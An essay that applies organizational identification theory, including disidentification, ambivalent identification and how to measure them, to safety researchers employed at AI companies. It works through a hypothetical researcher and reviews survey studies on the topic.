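# Ambivalent identification and disidentification among safety researchers at AI companies

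## Identifying with an employer, and the position of safety researchers

Organizational identification means defining oneself partly through membership of an organization, so that its successes and failures feel like one's own. Management scholars have written about it since at least the 1930s, usually as something employers want to increase. People can also disidentify with an organization, defining themselves partly by how they differ from it. Some members identify and disidentify with their organization at the same time, which psychologists call ambivalent identification.

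These ideas are hard to apply to safety researchers at AI companies, whose job is to study or reduce the risks of the systems their employers build and sell. Many came from a community whose members think such systems could be catastrophic, and they still have friends, readers and possible future employers there. They can call at least two groups "we", and those groups do not always want the same thing.

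### How a group becomes part of the self

In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Henri Tajfel and John Turner (1979), social psychologists at the University of Bristol, thought that group membership itself affected hostility between groups. They thought this effect was missing from an influential account that attributed hostility to competition for scarce things such as money, power or a prize. They drew on experiments that removed every ordinary reason for taking sides. The experimenters split subjects into two groups at random but told them a trivial test had decided the split. Each subject then filled in a booklet awarding money to pairs of other people, knowing only each person's code number and group. The subjects did not meet one another and could not award money to themselves.

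Subjects favoured their own group anyway. They also tended to accept less money for their own group if that gave it a bigger lead over the other. When experimenters later told subjects that the assignment was random, they still favoured their own group.

Critics replied that any mention of "groups" hinted at what the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner answered that only a tiny minority of subjects had some idea of the hypothesis, and that even those few did not always conform to it. They added that the objection doesn't explain why a hint would set off competition so easily, when the subjects could have teamed up to get as much money as possible from the experimenters. The second answer seems better, since people often misreport why they did something.

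Tajfel and Turner's own explanation starts from the assumption that people want to think well of themselves. A person's social identity is the part of their self-image that comes from the social categories they see themselves as belonging to. Whether belonging to a category helps or hurts that self-image depends on how the category compares with others. Members look for a favourable comparison, and when they cannot find one, they try to move to a better group or improve their own. Their choice depends partly on whether they believe individuals can change groups. When two groups are in open conflict, people call anyone who changes sides a "renegade" or "traitor".

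Football supporters show the same thing. A Barcelona fan, one of the examples in the overview chapter *Social identity theory*, says "we lost" and feels wretched despite not having played. The same fan may despise the club's owner, think the coach picks the wrong team and have hated every match this season, yet still say "we".

Blake Ashforth and Fred Mael (1989) applied social identity theory to the workplace in *Social Identity Theory and the Organization*, treating an employer as one of the categories people can use to define themselves. They expected people to identify more with an organization that has distinctive values and practices, prestige, and visible rivals. Shared history and daily contact also help, though the theory does not require them. They thought distinctiveness partly explains the missionary zeal of people in new and innovative organizations. A young AI company with a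 declared mission and a couple of famous competitors would seem to meet all of these conditions.

Groups created for a laboratory experiment end when the experiment does, so it is unclear how much those experiments can reveal about a career. Ashforth, Harrison and Corley (2008), in *Identification in Organizations*, reviewed the research and distinguished situated identification, which is triggered by cues in the surroundings, from deep identification, in which the organization has become part of how someone sees themselves across settings. An office and a badge can be enough to produce situated identification, but only deep identification would persist after a researcher goes home or leaves the company.

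### Commitment, satisfaction, trust and agreement

Ashforth and Mael distinguished identifying with an organization ("I am") from adopting its values ("I believe"). They wrote that someone can define themselves by a company and still disagree with its prevailing values, strategy or system of authority.

Ashforth, Harrison and Corley arranged definitions of identification from narrow to broad. On the narrow ones, to identify is to think of oneself as a member, to care about the membership and to have feelings about it. Broader ones add shared values and goals, and the broadest add behaviour. On a broad definition, a researcher who thinks their AI company is moving too fast identifies less with it for that reason. On a narrow definition, the same researcher can disagree strongly with the company and still identify strongly with it. Ashforth and colleagues put the narrow elements at the core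 and treat shared values as typical but not necessary. Their approach is more useful here because it allows for employees who are divided about their company.

Commitment is the concept most easily confused with identification. People who are committed to an organization have a positive attitude towards it but see it as separate from themselves. Ashforth and Mael gave the example of someone who is highly committed because the organization is useful for their career. That person could move to an organization that served their career better without losing anything that matters to them, whereas someone who identifies with the organization would lose part of their sense of self by leaving.

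Mael tested the distinction between identification and commitment on business and psychology students who had jobs. They responded to six statements about identification, such as that the organization's successes were their own, and to a standard 15-item commitment questionnaire. A statistical model with two underlying factors fitted the answers better than a model with one, though neither fitted especially well. The ratio of chi-squared to degrees of freedom, where lower is better, was 2.03 for the two-factor model and 2.46 for the one-factor model. Ashforth and colleagues reviewed later studies, which found that measures of identification and commitment are often strongly correlated but can be distinguished.

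Identification and commitment differ most visibly when things go badly for an employer, because employees who are only committed are somewhat less affected by its disgrace. Ashforth and colleagues cite a study by Herrbach in which identification, unlike commitment, was associated with negative emotions. They also describe how Port Authority employees felt anger, frustration and disappointment when the press attacked the agency's image as a humane organization.

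Job satisfaction, or how much someone likes the job, is also different from identification. Ashforth and colleagues report a meta-analysis by Riketta in which commitment was more closely linked than identification to satisfaction, while identification was more closely linked to work beyond the job description. A safety researcher might enjoy the problems, the colleagues and the pay without feeling that the company's successes are their own, or might be miserable there and still feel that they are.

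Johnson, Morgeson and Hekman, in *Cognitive and Affective Identification*, objected that the usual questionnaires record whether people define themselves as members of an organization but not how they feel about it. They measured the two separately and found, across three studies, that including feelings improved predictions of commitment, involvement and helpful conduct at work. They counted only positive feelings, such as pride. Ashforth and colleagues also allow for shame and guilt, depending on how the organization fares, so their version fits someone who says "we" of a company but feels uneasy about it.

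An employee can distrust a chief executive and still say "we" of the company, because trust in leaders concerns particular people. *“I Identify with Her,” “I Identify with Him”* (Ashforth, Schinoff and Rogers, 2016) uses the term personal identification for defining oneself in terms of another individual, which may or may not accompany identification with the organization. Ashforth and Mael had already pointed out that people can identify with a category itself, the way a marine identifies with being a marine. This lets them keep their faith in an organization despite misconduct by its managers. Attitudes toward the leader and the company are harder to separate under a charismatic founder, because identification with the founder can spread to the organization.

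Employers have reasons to encourage identification. The textbook chapter *Identity and the Organization Member* describes what Phillip Tompkins and George Cheney call "concertive control", in which employees who have absorbed the organization's premises discipline themselves and managers need to give fewer orders. When identification goes too far, according to Ashforth and colleagues, it can lead to automatic trust in other members, suppression of dissent and an inability to question whether the organization is acting ethically. These risks give staff whose job is to find fault with the product a reason to keep some distance from their employer.

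### Safety researchers and the safety community

OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes Claude, and Google DeepMind is Google's AI division. All three employ safety researchers. Published safety research, by company staff and others, gives an idea of the work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) surveys 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, and three activities account for 72 percent of them. Interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, makes up 34.9 percent. Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find out how it fails, makes up 19.3 percent. Alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, makes up 18.2 percent.

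Of these papers, 97.1 percent appeared at machine learning and language processing venues. The typical safety researcher is therefore also a machine learning researcher, who shares a professional identity and skills with the teams making models more powerful. Only about 1 percent of the papers study people, so safety research contains very little about the people who do it.

There are few safety researchers. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, though this estimate is rough and depends on who is counted. Ashforth and Mael would expect a small minority with a separate purpose, like these researchers, to notice the boundary between their own group and the rest of the company.

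The field also began as a cause. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who analysed highly capable AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this worry into a technical programme, including work on systems that collect a reward without doing the intended task and on ways for people to supervise work they cannot fully check. The field was also strongly influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It treats reducing these risks as a long-term moral priority, a conviction many people can hold before any company offers them a job.

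The safety community is the network of researchers, nonprofits, funders and online forums that grew up around these concerns. In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes their findings: close-knit networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone ends up thinking alike. Reputation matters in this community, so a company researcher's standing depends partly on people outside the company.

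Training programmes connect the community to the companies. MATS, one of the largest, runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or remotely. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that the programme has had 446 fellows over four years and that about 80 percent of alumni work in AI safety or security. Its mentors come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as the British government's AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research. Over one summer, fellows can therefore meet people who may later employ them at a company and others who may later criticise that company.

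Anthropic runs a fellowship programme, which it launched as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. The posting asks for applicants who "are motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". Anthropic reports that more than 35 percent of past fellows went on to full-time safety work at the company, and that many others took safety jobs elsewhere. The company is selecting for a conviction that applicants already hold and that their next employer would value just as much.

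The programmes count only their own alumni, so these figures don't establish what share of safety staff at the three companies came through one. Some staff came from university departments or moved from other teams, and may care little about the community.

### Two places to belong

Looking back on their article after 35 years in *Back to the Future* (2024), Ashforth and Mael wrote that they would now give less space to the organization and more to other targets of identification, because these "often matter even more". A safety researcher can identify with the company, its leaders, its stated mission, the safety team, the profession and the community outside. Ashforth and Mael had already noted in the original article that people often find their immediate work group more vivid than the large, abstract organization around it.

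They also argued that when people's identities make conflicting demands, merging them takes too much effort, so people rank them or keep them apart. The sociologists Patricia and Peter Adler found that players on a university basketball team came to see themselves as athletes first and students second, and so put less effort into their coursework. Other people act on whichever identity is under the most pressure and then explain the conflict away, like a salesman who says he would have lost the contract without the bribe.

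Safety researchers may do any of these things, but it is hard to show that they do. Most of the evidence from AI companies is public statements, and a statement can fit a concept without revealing what the speaker feels. It is still unclear how people who trust the safety community more than their own leaders manage that split while they remain employees, and how some of those who leave come to define themselves as critics of the company when others simply take another job.

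## The theory of mixed and hostile attachment to an organization

Until the late 1990s, theories of identification dealt mainly with people's ties to organizations they thought well of, so they did little to distinguish indifference from hostility. A former employee who rarely thinks about an AI company and one who now campaigns against it would both score low on a questionnaire about identifying with that company.

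### The expanded model

Dukerich, Kramer and McLean Parks (1998) treated identification and disidentification as separate quantities that can each be high or low. Vadera and Pratt (2013) used this scheme in *Love, Hate, Ambivalence, or Indifference?* to explain why employees commit crimes at work. Elsbach (1999), in *An expanded model of organizational identification*, added three forms to ordinary identification: disidentification, neutral identification and "schizo-identification", which later writers call ambivalent identification. Researchers call this the expanded model.

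| | Low disidentification | High disidentification |
|---|---|---|
| **High identification** | Identification | Ambivalent identification |
| **Low identification** | Neutral identification | Disidentification |

Dukerich and colleagues describe over-identification and under-identification as unhealthy extremes. An over-identified employee cannot think of herself as anything but a member of the organization, and an under-identified one cannot or does not care to identify with it. Neutral identification is a healthier state in which a person deliberately keeps the organization out of their self-definition, whether as supporter or as opponent. A contractor who takes pride in staying out of his clients' quarrels is neutral, while one who is simply bored is under-identified. The grid puts both in the same corner, which is a weakness.

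Elsbach defines disidentification as feeling actively separate from an organization and seeing oneself and the organization as opposed, like rivals or enemies. Low identification requires neither. According to Vadera and Pratt, people who strongly disidentify still treat the organization as central to who they are, and they feel better about themselves for being unlike it. Their example is distributors for Amway, a direct-selling company, who set up and maintained websites denouncing it. A distributor who had merely lost interest would not do this. If the company fell into disgrace, someone who identified with it would feel hurt, someone who disidentified might feel vindicated, and a neutral person would have no personal stake.

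Vadera and Pratt predict that offenders who hate their employer will steal or sabotage to hurt it, while indifferent offenders will take bribes or trade on inside information without caring what happens to it. They offer anecdotes but no data. In one, a bank teller who had come to dislike his bank after a reorganization started cashing bad cheques, even forged ones. He still worked there, so people evidently can turn on an employer without leaving first. But Vadera and Pratt admit that such anecdotes don't show whether the person's identity had anything to do with the crime.

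In de-identification, an earlier identification fades and no opposition takes its place. On the grid, a person who de-identifies moves from the top left to the bottom left, while a person who comes to disidentify also moves to the right. Ashforth, Harrison and Corley report that people changing roles often try to forget the old one so they can settle into the new one. They add that leaving is harder, and carries more risk of depression, for people who defined themselves strongly and exclusively by what they left. A researcher with friends and a reputation outside the company should therefore find it easier to de-identify.

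Ambivalence can look like neutrality, since ambivalent and neutral employees might both tick the middle of a scale. *Ambivalence in Organizations* (Ashforth, Rogers and colleagues, 2014) defines ambivalence as having positive and negative orientations toward the same thing at the same time. This differs from uncertainty, in which a person has no clear reaction. Ambivalence, unlike neutrality, is usually uncomfortable, and the more the issue matters, the more people want to relieve the discomfort.

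Vadera and Pratt think this discomfort makes it easy for events to push ambivalent employees toward strong hostility or strong devotion. They rely on ambivalence-amplification theory, which Katz and Glass developed from experiments on attitudes to stigmatized groups. In one experiment, white subjects asked to give someone a strong electric shock came to think worse of that person if the person was black, but not if the person was white. When white subjects evaluated people with likeable traits, they responded unusually warmly if the person was black. By analogy, a scandal could turn ambivalent employees against their employer, and something admirable could make them too devoted to it. The analogy is loose, though, because the subjects were judging strangers in a laboratory and did not belong to the stigmatized groups, whereas employees belong to the organization and may have worked there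 for years.

### Mixed feelings, divided loyalties and distrust of leaders

People can be at odds with their employer in several ways, only some of which are ambivalent identification. Ruth, a hypothetical researcher, tests language models for deception at an AI company. She came to the job through the safety community, and most of her friends are still in it. The theorists were not writing about AI companies, so predictions about her are extrapolations.

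Suppose Ruth has mixed feelings about the company itself. She is proud when it publishes a good safety paper and ashamed when it rushes out a model, and she says "we" in both cases. Vadera and Pratt allow for two versions of this. She might identify with some of the company's values and disidentify with others, or she might be both drawn to and repelled by the same thing, such as its ambition.

*Ambivalent identification as a moderator* gives two reasons why Ruth's attachment should guide her conduct less than it would if she simply identified with the company. People act on a view of themselves mainly when they are sure of it, and being torn takes energy they could have spent acting on it. So she would probably stay through ordinary months, but her staying wouldn't mean she was loyal. She would speak up unevenly, defending the company at a party and attacking it in a meeting the next morning.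 If she left, it would probably be soon after a conspicuous event, and her leaving would surprise people who had only heard her defend the company.

Now suppose Ruth likes both the company and the safety community, but they make incompatible demands on her. Her friends are circulating an open letter asking companies to stop training larger models, and her employer opposes it. Ashforth, Harrison and Corley call this identity conflict. They think people live with a lot of it because most conflicts are minor or latent. Employees in a Japanese candy factory, for example, saw themselves as both employees and something like family, and the tension surfaced only occasionally. Conflict becomes a problem when it comes into the open, concerns something important, and involves two groups the person identifies with.

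This Ruth could stay for years without strain, keeping quiet about the subjects on which her two groups disagree. The letter would force her to choose. She might also leave without any grievance, move to a nonprofit and gradually stop thinking about the company, which would be de-identification. Her loyalty to a second group need not harm the company, either. Ashforth, Harrison and Corley describe a study of staff who linked different groups in health care organizations. Strong attachment to their own group was associated with less productive work between groups if they identified weakly with the organization, and with more productive work if they identified strongly with it. But groups inside an organization are presumably easier to reconcile with it than an outside community that sometimes campaigns against it.

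Ruth might instead believe in the company's mission but think its executives have abandoned it. Split identification means identifying with an institution's ideals or community while rejecting its leadership or structure, and researchers have found it among Catholics after the church's abuse scandals. *Relational Identity and Identification* (Sluss and Ashforth, 2007) treats a working relationship, such as the one between manager and subordinate, as something a person can identify with in its own right. A subordinate can understand what the relationship involves and still refuse to define herself by it.

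In this position, Ruth has a reason to stay, because she thinks the mission belongs to her as much as to the executives. She should also be the most willing to speak up, and she will quote the company's own promises when she does. If she leaves, she will look for an organization with the same mission or try to found one, and she will say the company betrayed what it stood for.

These cases differ in what would happen if the board replaced the chief executive. The Ruth who distrusts the leadership would have much less to complain about. The Ruth with two loyalties would still have to decide about the letter. The Ruth with mixed feelings about the company would feel better only to the extent that the chief executive had been one of the things she disliked. This fits what Ashforth, Harrison and Corley call the identity-matching principle, that attachment to a target best predicts behaviour toward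 that target. In a meta-analysis they cite, people's intention to leave an organization was more closely related to their attachment to the organization than to their attachment to their work group.

Employees can be in more than one of these situations at once, and one situation can turn into another. People's attachments at work tend to rise and fall together, and Amway's salespeople often saw the company through their relationship with their own managers. Distrust of executives could in time become mixed feelings about the whole company.

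### Four responses to ambivalence

Ashforth, Rogers and colleagues sort people's responses to strong ambivalence by how much attention they give to each side of it.

Avoidance means giving little attention to either side of the ambivalence. People deny the problem, put it out of their minds, distract themselves or vent, as the staff of an advertising agency did when they mocked their managers in skits at the Christmas party. They may also separate the good from the bad so that the two no longer conflict, which psychologists call splitting. Sports fans do this when they love a team and blame the coach for its defeats. Splitting complicates the case of the Ruth who distrusts her leaders. An employee who praises the mission and blames the chief executive may have judged both correctly, or she may be protecting her attachment by blaming one person for everything bad, and she could use the same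 words in either case.

In domination, people strengthen one side of their ambivalence until it overwhelms the other. Ashforth, Rogers and colleagues think this can reverse suddenly, citing the story of two directors of an opera company. For two years the artistic director and the administrative director never disagreed and always presented a united front to the board. Then the administrative director intruded on his colleague's authority. They stopped dealing with each other, and the artistic director vilified his colleague until the board fired him. This is the theory's nearest equivalent to an enthusiastic insider who becomes a public enemy. However, the main evidence that the artistic director had doubts all along is that he later turned on his colleague, and the same reasoning could explain any quarrel.

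Compromise gives moderate attention to both sides, and it can be done badly. A fire captain who gets a call from a district known for false alarms can account for both possibilities by sending a few firefighters at full speed. If he sends the whole crew slowly, he is wrong whether or not there is a fire. A researcher who works half-heartedly on a launch she thinks is unsafe makes the same mistake. People can also compromise by alternating between the two sides. Staff at a Girl Scout camp, who identified with the organization but disliked its wholesomeness, kept up a professional image in public and made fun of its symbols in private.

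Ashforth, Rogers and colleagues use the term "holism" for accepting both sides fully at once. Their example is a study of consultants who assessed their own employers from within, which is close to what safety researchers do. These consultants felt attached as employees and detached as judges, and some came to regard being "outsiders within" as a strength.

Each response suits particular conditions:

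- Avoidance works best when nobody has to act soon, or when the person has little power.
- Domination also suits people with little power. It works best when they must choose between incompatible options, when one side is actually counterproductive, or when the core of both sides does not need preserving.
- Compromise needs at least moderate freedom to act, and a situation in which neither side is enough alone.
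- Holism needs a lot of freedom, and a situation in which both sides deserve to survive intact.

These are conditions under which a response works, but people do not always choose what works. Ashforth, Rogers and colleagues are more tentative about what people will actually do. They suggest that someone may begin with avoidance and move towards holism as easier responses fail, or move back if overwhelmed. It would be reasonable to expect junior researchers to avoid the issue or pick a side, and senior ones to look for compromises, but that goes beyond what the framework claims. The framework also leaves out people who take an easily available exit, such as quitting.

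They define a response as working if it makes the employee's ambivalence less intense. By that definition, a response that calmed Ruth down would work even if the model she was worried about shipped unchanged. The definition also fits holism poorly, because holism preserves both sides of the ambivalence and, as they concede, may not relieve the discomfort at all. Their evidence is mostly other people's case studies, which they reinterpreted, sometimes inferring that ambivalence was present.

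Onlookers also expect consistency. People who alternate between loyalty and criticism can seem hypocritical, and so can people who hold both attitudes at once, at least in the short run. A company researcher whose friends are in the safety community would have an incentive to sound more settled in her views than she is.

Companies can reduce ambivalence in individuals by giving opposed goals to separate teams. A safety team can then focus on risks and a product team on releases without either feeling torn, though someone senior has to reconcile the two goals. For-profit hospitals do the opposite when they expect the same medical staff to weigh patients' needs against costs. Because a company can send mixed messages even if none of its employees is ambivalent, mixed messages from AI companies are poor evidence of how individual researchers feel.

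### Moods, attitudes or talk?

The model's two axes may not be as separate as it requires. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2013), in *Dis-identification in Organizations and Its Role in the Workplace*, surveyed 304 employees of eight organizations in Taiwan and concluded that identification and disidentification were not independent. *Being the Same and Being the Different Simultaneously* reports survey data that favour treating them as distinct constructs rather than two ends of one scale. Both findings could be right, since distinct things can be correlated, as height and weight are. But if high identification nearly always went with low disidentification, almost no one would fall in the ambivalent corner of the grid.

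Kreiner and Ashforth (2004), in *Evidence toward an expanded model of organizational identification*, found people with ambivalent identification. *Extending the expanded model of organizational identification to occupations* reports that all four forms of identification with an occupation were distinguishable among 251 customer service representatives at an Indian call centre. It seems fair to assume that ambivalent employees exist, but how many there are remains open.

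Ambivalent employees may not stay ambivalent for long. Ashforth, Harrison and Corley's distinction between situated and deep identification also applies here, because a bad meeting could produce an hour of hostility that has little to do with how someone sees herself. Ashforth, Rogers and colleagues cite research in which mood, recent cues and other people's opinions swayed ambivalent attitudes more easily than other attitudes. A single day's answer is therefore weaker evidence of an ambivalent employee's attitude than of a settled employee's. This is a problem for the model because few studies follow people over time.

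Much ambivalence at work can be explained without reference to identity. *Rethinking Resistance and Recognizing Ambivalence* (Piderit, 2000) describes employees' reactions to organizational change as attitudes with several dimensions, so an employee can support a change in one respect and resist it in another. Many people also have mixed opinions of companies they don't identify with, such as their phone company. The best argument for considering identity is that people who identify with an organization feel its failures as their own, so a researcher who is ashamed of a launch she had no part in is showing more than a mixed opinion. Where a statement contains only approval and disapproval, "mixed attitude" is the safer description.

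One objection is that these forms of attachment are products of how people talk, and it is perhaps the hardest to answer with public evidence. Ashforth, Harrison and Corley cite research suggesting that people make sense of their careers partly through the conventions of storytelling, such as turning points, antagonists, redemption and a moral. A resignation letter can easily include all of these. Its writer may describe years of growing doubt because the doubt was real or because such letters usually describe it. The Girl Scout staff would have seemed loyal to anyone who met them only in public. But Ashforth, Harrison and Corley also think people can act their way into an identity. Someone who repeatedly tells the story of their disillusionment may become more disillusioned, so talk can matter even when it describes the past inaccurately.

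### Is disidentification ever useful?

Most research on disidentification has studied the harm it does to organizations. Mohamed, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, the Unconscious, and the Dynamic*, a conference symposium in which Elsbach took part, questioned the habit of treating it as dysfunctional. They also noted that researchers disagree on what it is and how it works, and have hardly studied how it changes. Their own broad definition covers any perceived separation from a trait, a role or a group, including not thinking of oneself as a smoker, and does not require hostility. Differences in definition may explain some of the disagreement about whether disidentification is healthy, since benefits are easier to find in a sense of separation than in hostility.

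Vadera and Pratt had already suggested that mild disidentification could supply a critical voice in a group that is too cohesive. The case for this rests partly on the costs of strong identification, which go beyond suppressed dissent. Conroy, Henle and colleagues (2017) reviewed these costs in *Where there is light, there is dark* and found evidence linking strong identification to unethical behaviour, resistance to change and lower performance. But they also cite a meta-analysis in which identification correlated with desirable attitudes (0.41) and desirable behaviour (0.29), so employers have little reason to want a sceptical workforce.

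Ambivalence may also be useful. Ashforth, Rogers and colleagues describe a study of network marketing firms by Pratt and Rosa, in which newcomers who felt little ambivalence ended up weakly committed. They favour the explanation that people become committed to something by choosing it despite knowing its drawbacks. If that holds for safety researchers, those who joined with open misgivings might stay longer than the enthusiasts.

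None of this shows that critics inside an AI company change what the company does. Someone who disidentifies may find faults that others miss, but colleagues may ignore her because they can tell she is against them. They could find an ambivalent critic easier to listen to because she still says "we".

### What the theory predicts

Surveys, experiments and the public record can test several of these ideas.

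- Employees who score high on both identification and disidentification should exist in more than trivial numbers, and should differ from those who score low on both.
- Identification should predict conduct less well among ambivalent employees than among others.
- A conspicuous event, such as a broken promise or a respected colleague's resignation, should move ambivalent employees further than neutral ones. An admirable act by the company should move them as well, in its favour.
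- Employees who distrust the leadership but share the mission should direct their demands at leaders and, if they leave, go somewhere with similar aims. Those torn between the company and the safety community should be able to leave without attacking anyone.
- Former employees who disidentify should keep returning to the company as a subject years later, and those who de-identify should stop mentioning it. Silence counts for less where a legal agreement might explain it.
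- If ambivalence is mainly a way of talking, the same people should sound torn to one audience and settled to another, and anonymous surveys should disagree with signed statements.

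## Measuring ambivalent identification in surveys of employees

To find employees who identify and disidentify with their company at the same time, researchers need a questionnaire that distinguishes them from loyal, hostile and indifferent colleagues.

### Why one scale hides ambivalence

Suppose an AI company asks its staff to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they identify with it and, separately, how strongly they disidentify with it. Ruth, the hypothetical researcher who is proud of the company's safety papers and ashamed of its rushed launches, scores 4 on both. If the company had asked only about identification, it could not have distinguished her from a loyal colleague.

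Attitude researchers get round this by asking about the positive and negative sides separately and combining the answers in an index:

(P + N)/2 − |P − N|

P is the strength of the positive reaction and N the strength of the negative one. The first part of the formula is their average, and the second part subtracts the gap between them, so the index is high only when both reactions are strong and about equal. Ruth's scores give 4 − 0 = 4. A loyal colleague with P = 4 and N = 1 gets 2.5 − 3 = −0.5.

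| | P | N | P − N | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Loyal colleague | 4 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Hostile colleague | 1 | 4 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Indifferent colleague | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A single scale from hostile to devoted would roughly measure the difference P − N, which is zero for both Ruth and the indifferent colleague, but their index scores differ. The index depends mostly on the weaker of the two reactions. One more point on the weaker reaction adds 1.5, while one more point on the stronger reaction subtracts 0.5. That seems right, since people are torn only to the extent that their weaker reaction can compete with the stronger one. But the indifferent colleague also scores higher than the loyal one, although neither is torn, so small differences between low scores don't mean much.

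Researchers can also ask people directly whether they have mixed feelings. This question picks up people who feel torn and some who are just unsure what they think, while the index picks up anyone who reports both identification and disidentification, even if they haven't noticed a conflict. Results from the two methods correlate only modestly, so the methods will often classify different people as ambivalent. A researcher who loves her safety team and despises the company's sales operation, but thinks of them separately, could get a high index and truthfully deny having mixed feelings. A new hire who has not yet formed a view might get a low index and report mixed feelings.

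### Kreiner and Ashforth's four scales

Kreiner and Ashforth asked people directly. They used six statements for each of the four forms of identification, and people indicated how far they agreed with each statement. Mullins, End and Carlin (2010), in *Validating Kreiner and Ashforth’s Organizational Identification Measure in an Engineering Context*, give a typical statement from each scale:

- Identification: "This organization's successes are my successes."
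- Disidentification: "I am embarrassed to be part of this organization."
- Ambivalent identification: "I have contradictory feelings about this organization."
- Neutral identification: "I give little thought to the concerns of this organization."

Kreiner and Ashforth adapted the identification statements from Mael's earlier questionnaire. Their disidentification scale is meant for people who have distanced themselves from an employer but still work there, so it suits safety researchers who stay.

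Kreiner and Ashforth surveyed 330 employed adults to check whether the 24 statements formed four distinct scales or only measured how much people liked their employer. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which answers should rise and fall together, then test how well that grouping reproduces the pattern in the data. The results supported four distinct scales, though Kreiner and Ashforth called the study exploratory.

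A factor analysis groups the questionnaire's statements, so it doesn't show how many people belong in each corner of the grid. Each respondent gets four scores, and can score 4 for identification and 3 for ambivalence. To say what share of employees is ambivalent, researchers would have to choose the minimum score that counts as ambivalent.

Mullins and colleagues report that neutral identification correlated strongly with disidentification in the 2004 survey, and that Kreiner and Ashforth warned that very detached employees might do their jobs worse than the word "neutral" suggests. The neutral scale's statement about giving little thought to the organization may be part of the problem, since a bored employee would agree with it at least as readily as a deliberately neutral one.

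*Extending the expanded model of organizational identification to occupations* offers a different kind of evidence that the four forms are distinct. Its survey of Indian call-centre staff also measured ten features of the person and the situation, and five aspects of how well people were adjusting to the work. Each form of identification with the occupation correlated with a different set of these. This is more persuasive than a factor analysis alone, because scales that measured the same thing should have the same correlates.

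The occupational version matters for safety researchers because they could be torn about their company but sure of their profession. Each survey statement would therefore have to specify the company or the profession. The correlates found in a call centre may not apply to safety researchers. *Investigating occupational disidentification* (2017) treats rejecting one's occupation as a way of coping with its low prestige, and safety researchers probably have less need to cope this way.

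### Is ambivalence just mild hostility?

The most troublesome result for the ambivalence scale comes from Mullins and colleagues, who gave all four scales to 72 employees at two sites of an engineering company in the American Midwest. Scores for ambivalence and disidentification correlated at 0.83, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Measurement error makes correlations look weaker, and the standard correction for it raises this one to about 0.92. Ambivalence also correlated at −0.41 with identification, even though ambivalent people are supposed to identify with the organization too. The employees who reported contradictory feelings seem mostly to have been those who liked the company less.

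However, very few of these employees were hostile. The average disidentification score was 1.18 out of 5 at one site and 1.62 at the other. When nearly everyone answers 1, a handful of unhappy people who agree with both sets of statements can produce a very high correlation in a sample of 72.

The wording may also contribute. People who are embarrassed to be part of an organization still feel implicated in it. Becker and Tausch (2014) describe a different state, detachment, in which a person formally belongs to the group but has severed any psychological tie to it, perhaps after a moral conflict. A detached employee might be no more embarrassed by the company than by its competitors, so a scale that measures embarrassment could miss detached employees and detect ambivalent ones.

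Later studies have mostly compared ambivalence with something other than disidentification. *Ambivalent identification as a moderator* reports a survey of 198 employees, most of them from Facebook groups, using German scales with three statements each. Treating identification and ambivalence as a single factor made the statistical model fit clearly worse, raising a standard measure of misfit from 0.076 to 0.127, so ambivalence is more than low identification. But the survey did not include the disidentification scale, so it does not resolve the doubt raised by the results from the engineering company.

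Chang and colleagues measured identification and disidentification in Taiwan but left out ambivalence. They argue that ambivalent identification results when two incompatible identities meet, and so should not count as a separate form. If they are right, researchers could drop the ambivalence scale and calculate ambivalence from the other two scales, much as the index does.

That would work only if the other two scales, identification and disidentification, are separate enough, and in the Taiwanese data they were. A two-factor model fitted much better than a one-factor model, scoring 0.90 against 0.71 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. The two scales correlated at only −0.21, so many people could score high on both.

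The Taiwanese figures also allow a rough guess at how many such people there were. On scales from 1 to 6, identification averaged 3.88 and disidentification 2.55. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, about 7 percent of the 304 employees, or some 22 people, would have been above the midpoint on both. That is about half of those above the midpoint on disidentification. Scores for hostility are often lopsided, so the real numbers could be quite different. Even so, it is plausible that many employees who have turned against their organization still identify with it.

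### What goes with ambivalence

According to Mullins and colleagues, Kreiner and Ashforth found three predictors of ambivalent identification. None of these surveys was about AI companies, so the AI examples here are inferences.

- Intrarole conflict means that one job makes incompatible demands. A safety researcher would face it if her manager wanted a candid list of a model's dangers and also expected her to help get the model released on schedule.
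- Organizational identity incongruence means that the organization seems to be two things that do not go together. A company that describes itself as a safety organization while competing to build the most capable models could strike its staff this way.
- Psychological contract breach means that employees believe their employer has broken a promise, which need not be a written one. A company might promise a safety team computing power and then give it to a product team.

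A company could repair the broken promise by handing over the computing power. The incongruence would be much harder to fix, because the company's business may depend on keeping both identities. Researchers who are ambivalent because of the incongruence will probably stay ambivalent even when managers treat them well.

The same experiences can also go with other forms of attachment. Zagenczyk, Gibney and colleagues argue in *Psychological Contracts and Organizational Identification* that a broken promise lowers identification and raises disidentification, because employees conclude that the organization does not value their work or care about their well-being. In the two studies in *Exploring organizational obstruction and the expanded model of organizational identification* (Gibney, Zagenczyk and colleagues, 2011), employees' sense that their employer was getting in their way predicted disidentification,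 ambivalent identification and neutral identification. A researcher whose company let her down is therefore not necessarily torn, since she might instead be hostile or have stopped caring.

Mullins and colleagues surveyed the engineers again after four months. Between the two surveys, the company announced a proposed change to its pension plan, which was a possible breach. At the older site, average disidentification rose from 1.18 to 1.55 and neutral identification from 1.26 to 1.45. Ambivalence rose from 1.54 to 1.68, a change small enough to be chance. Nothing changed significantly at the newer site.

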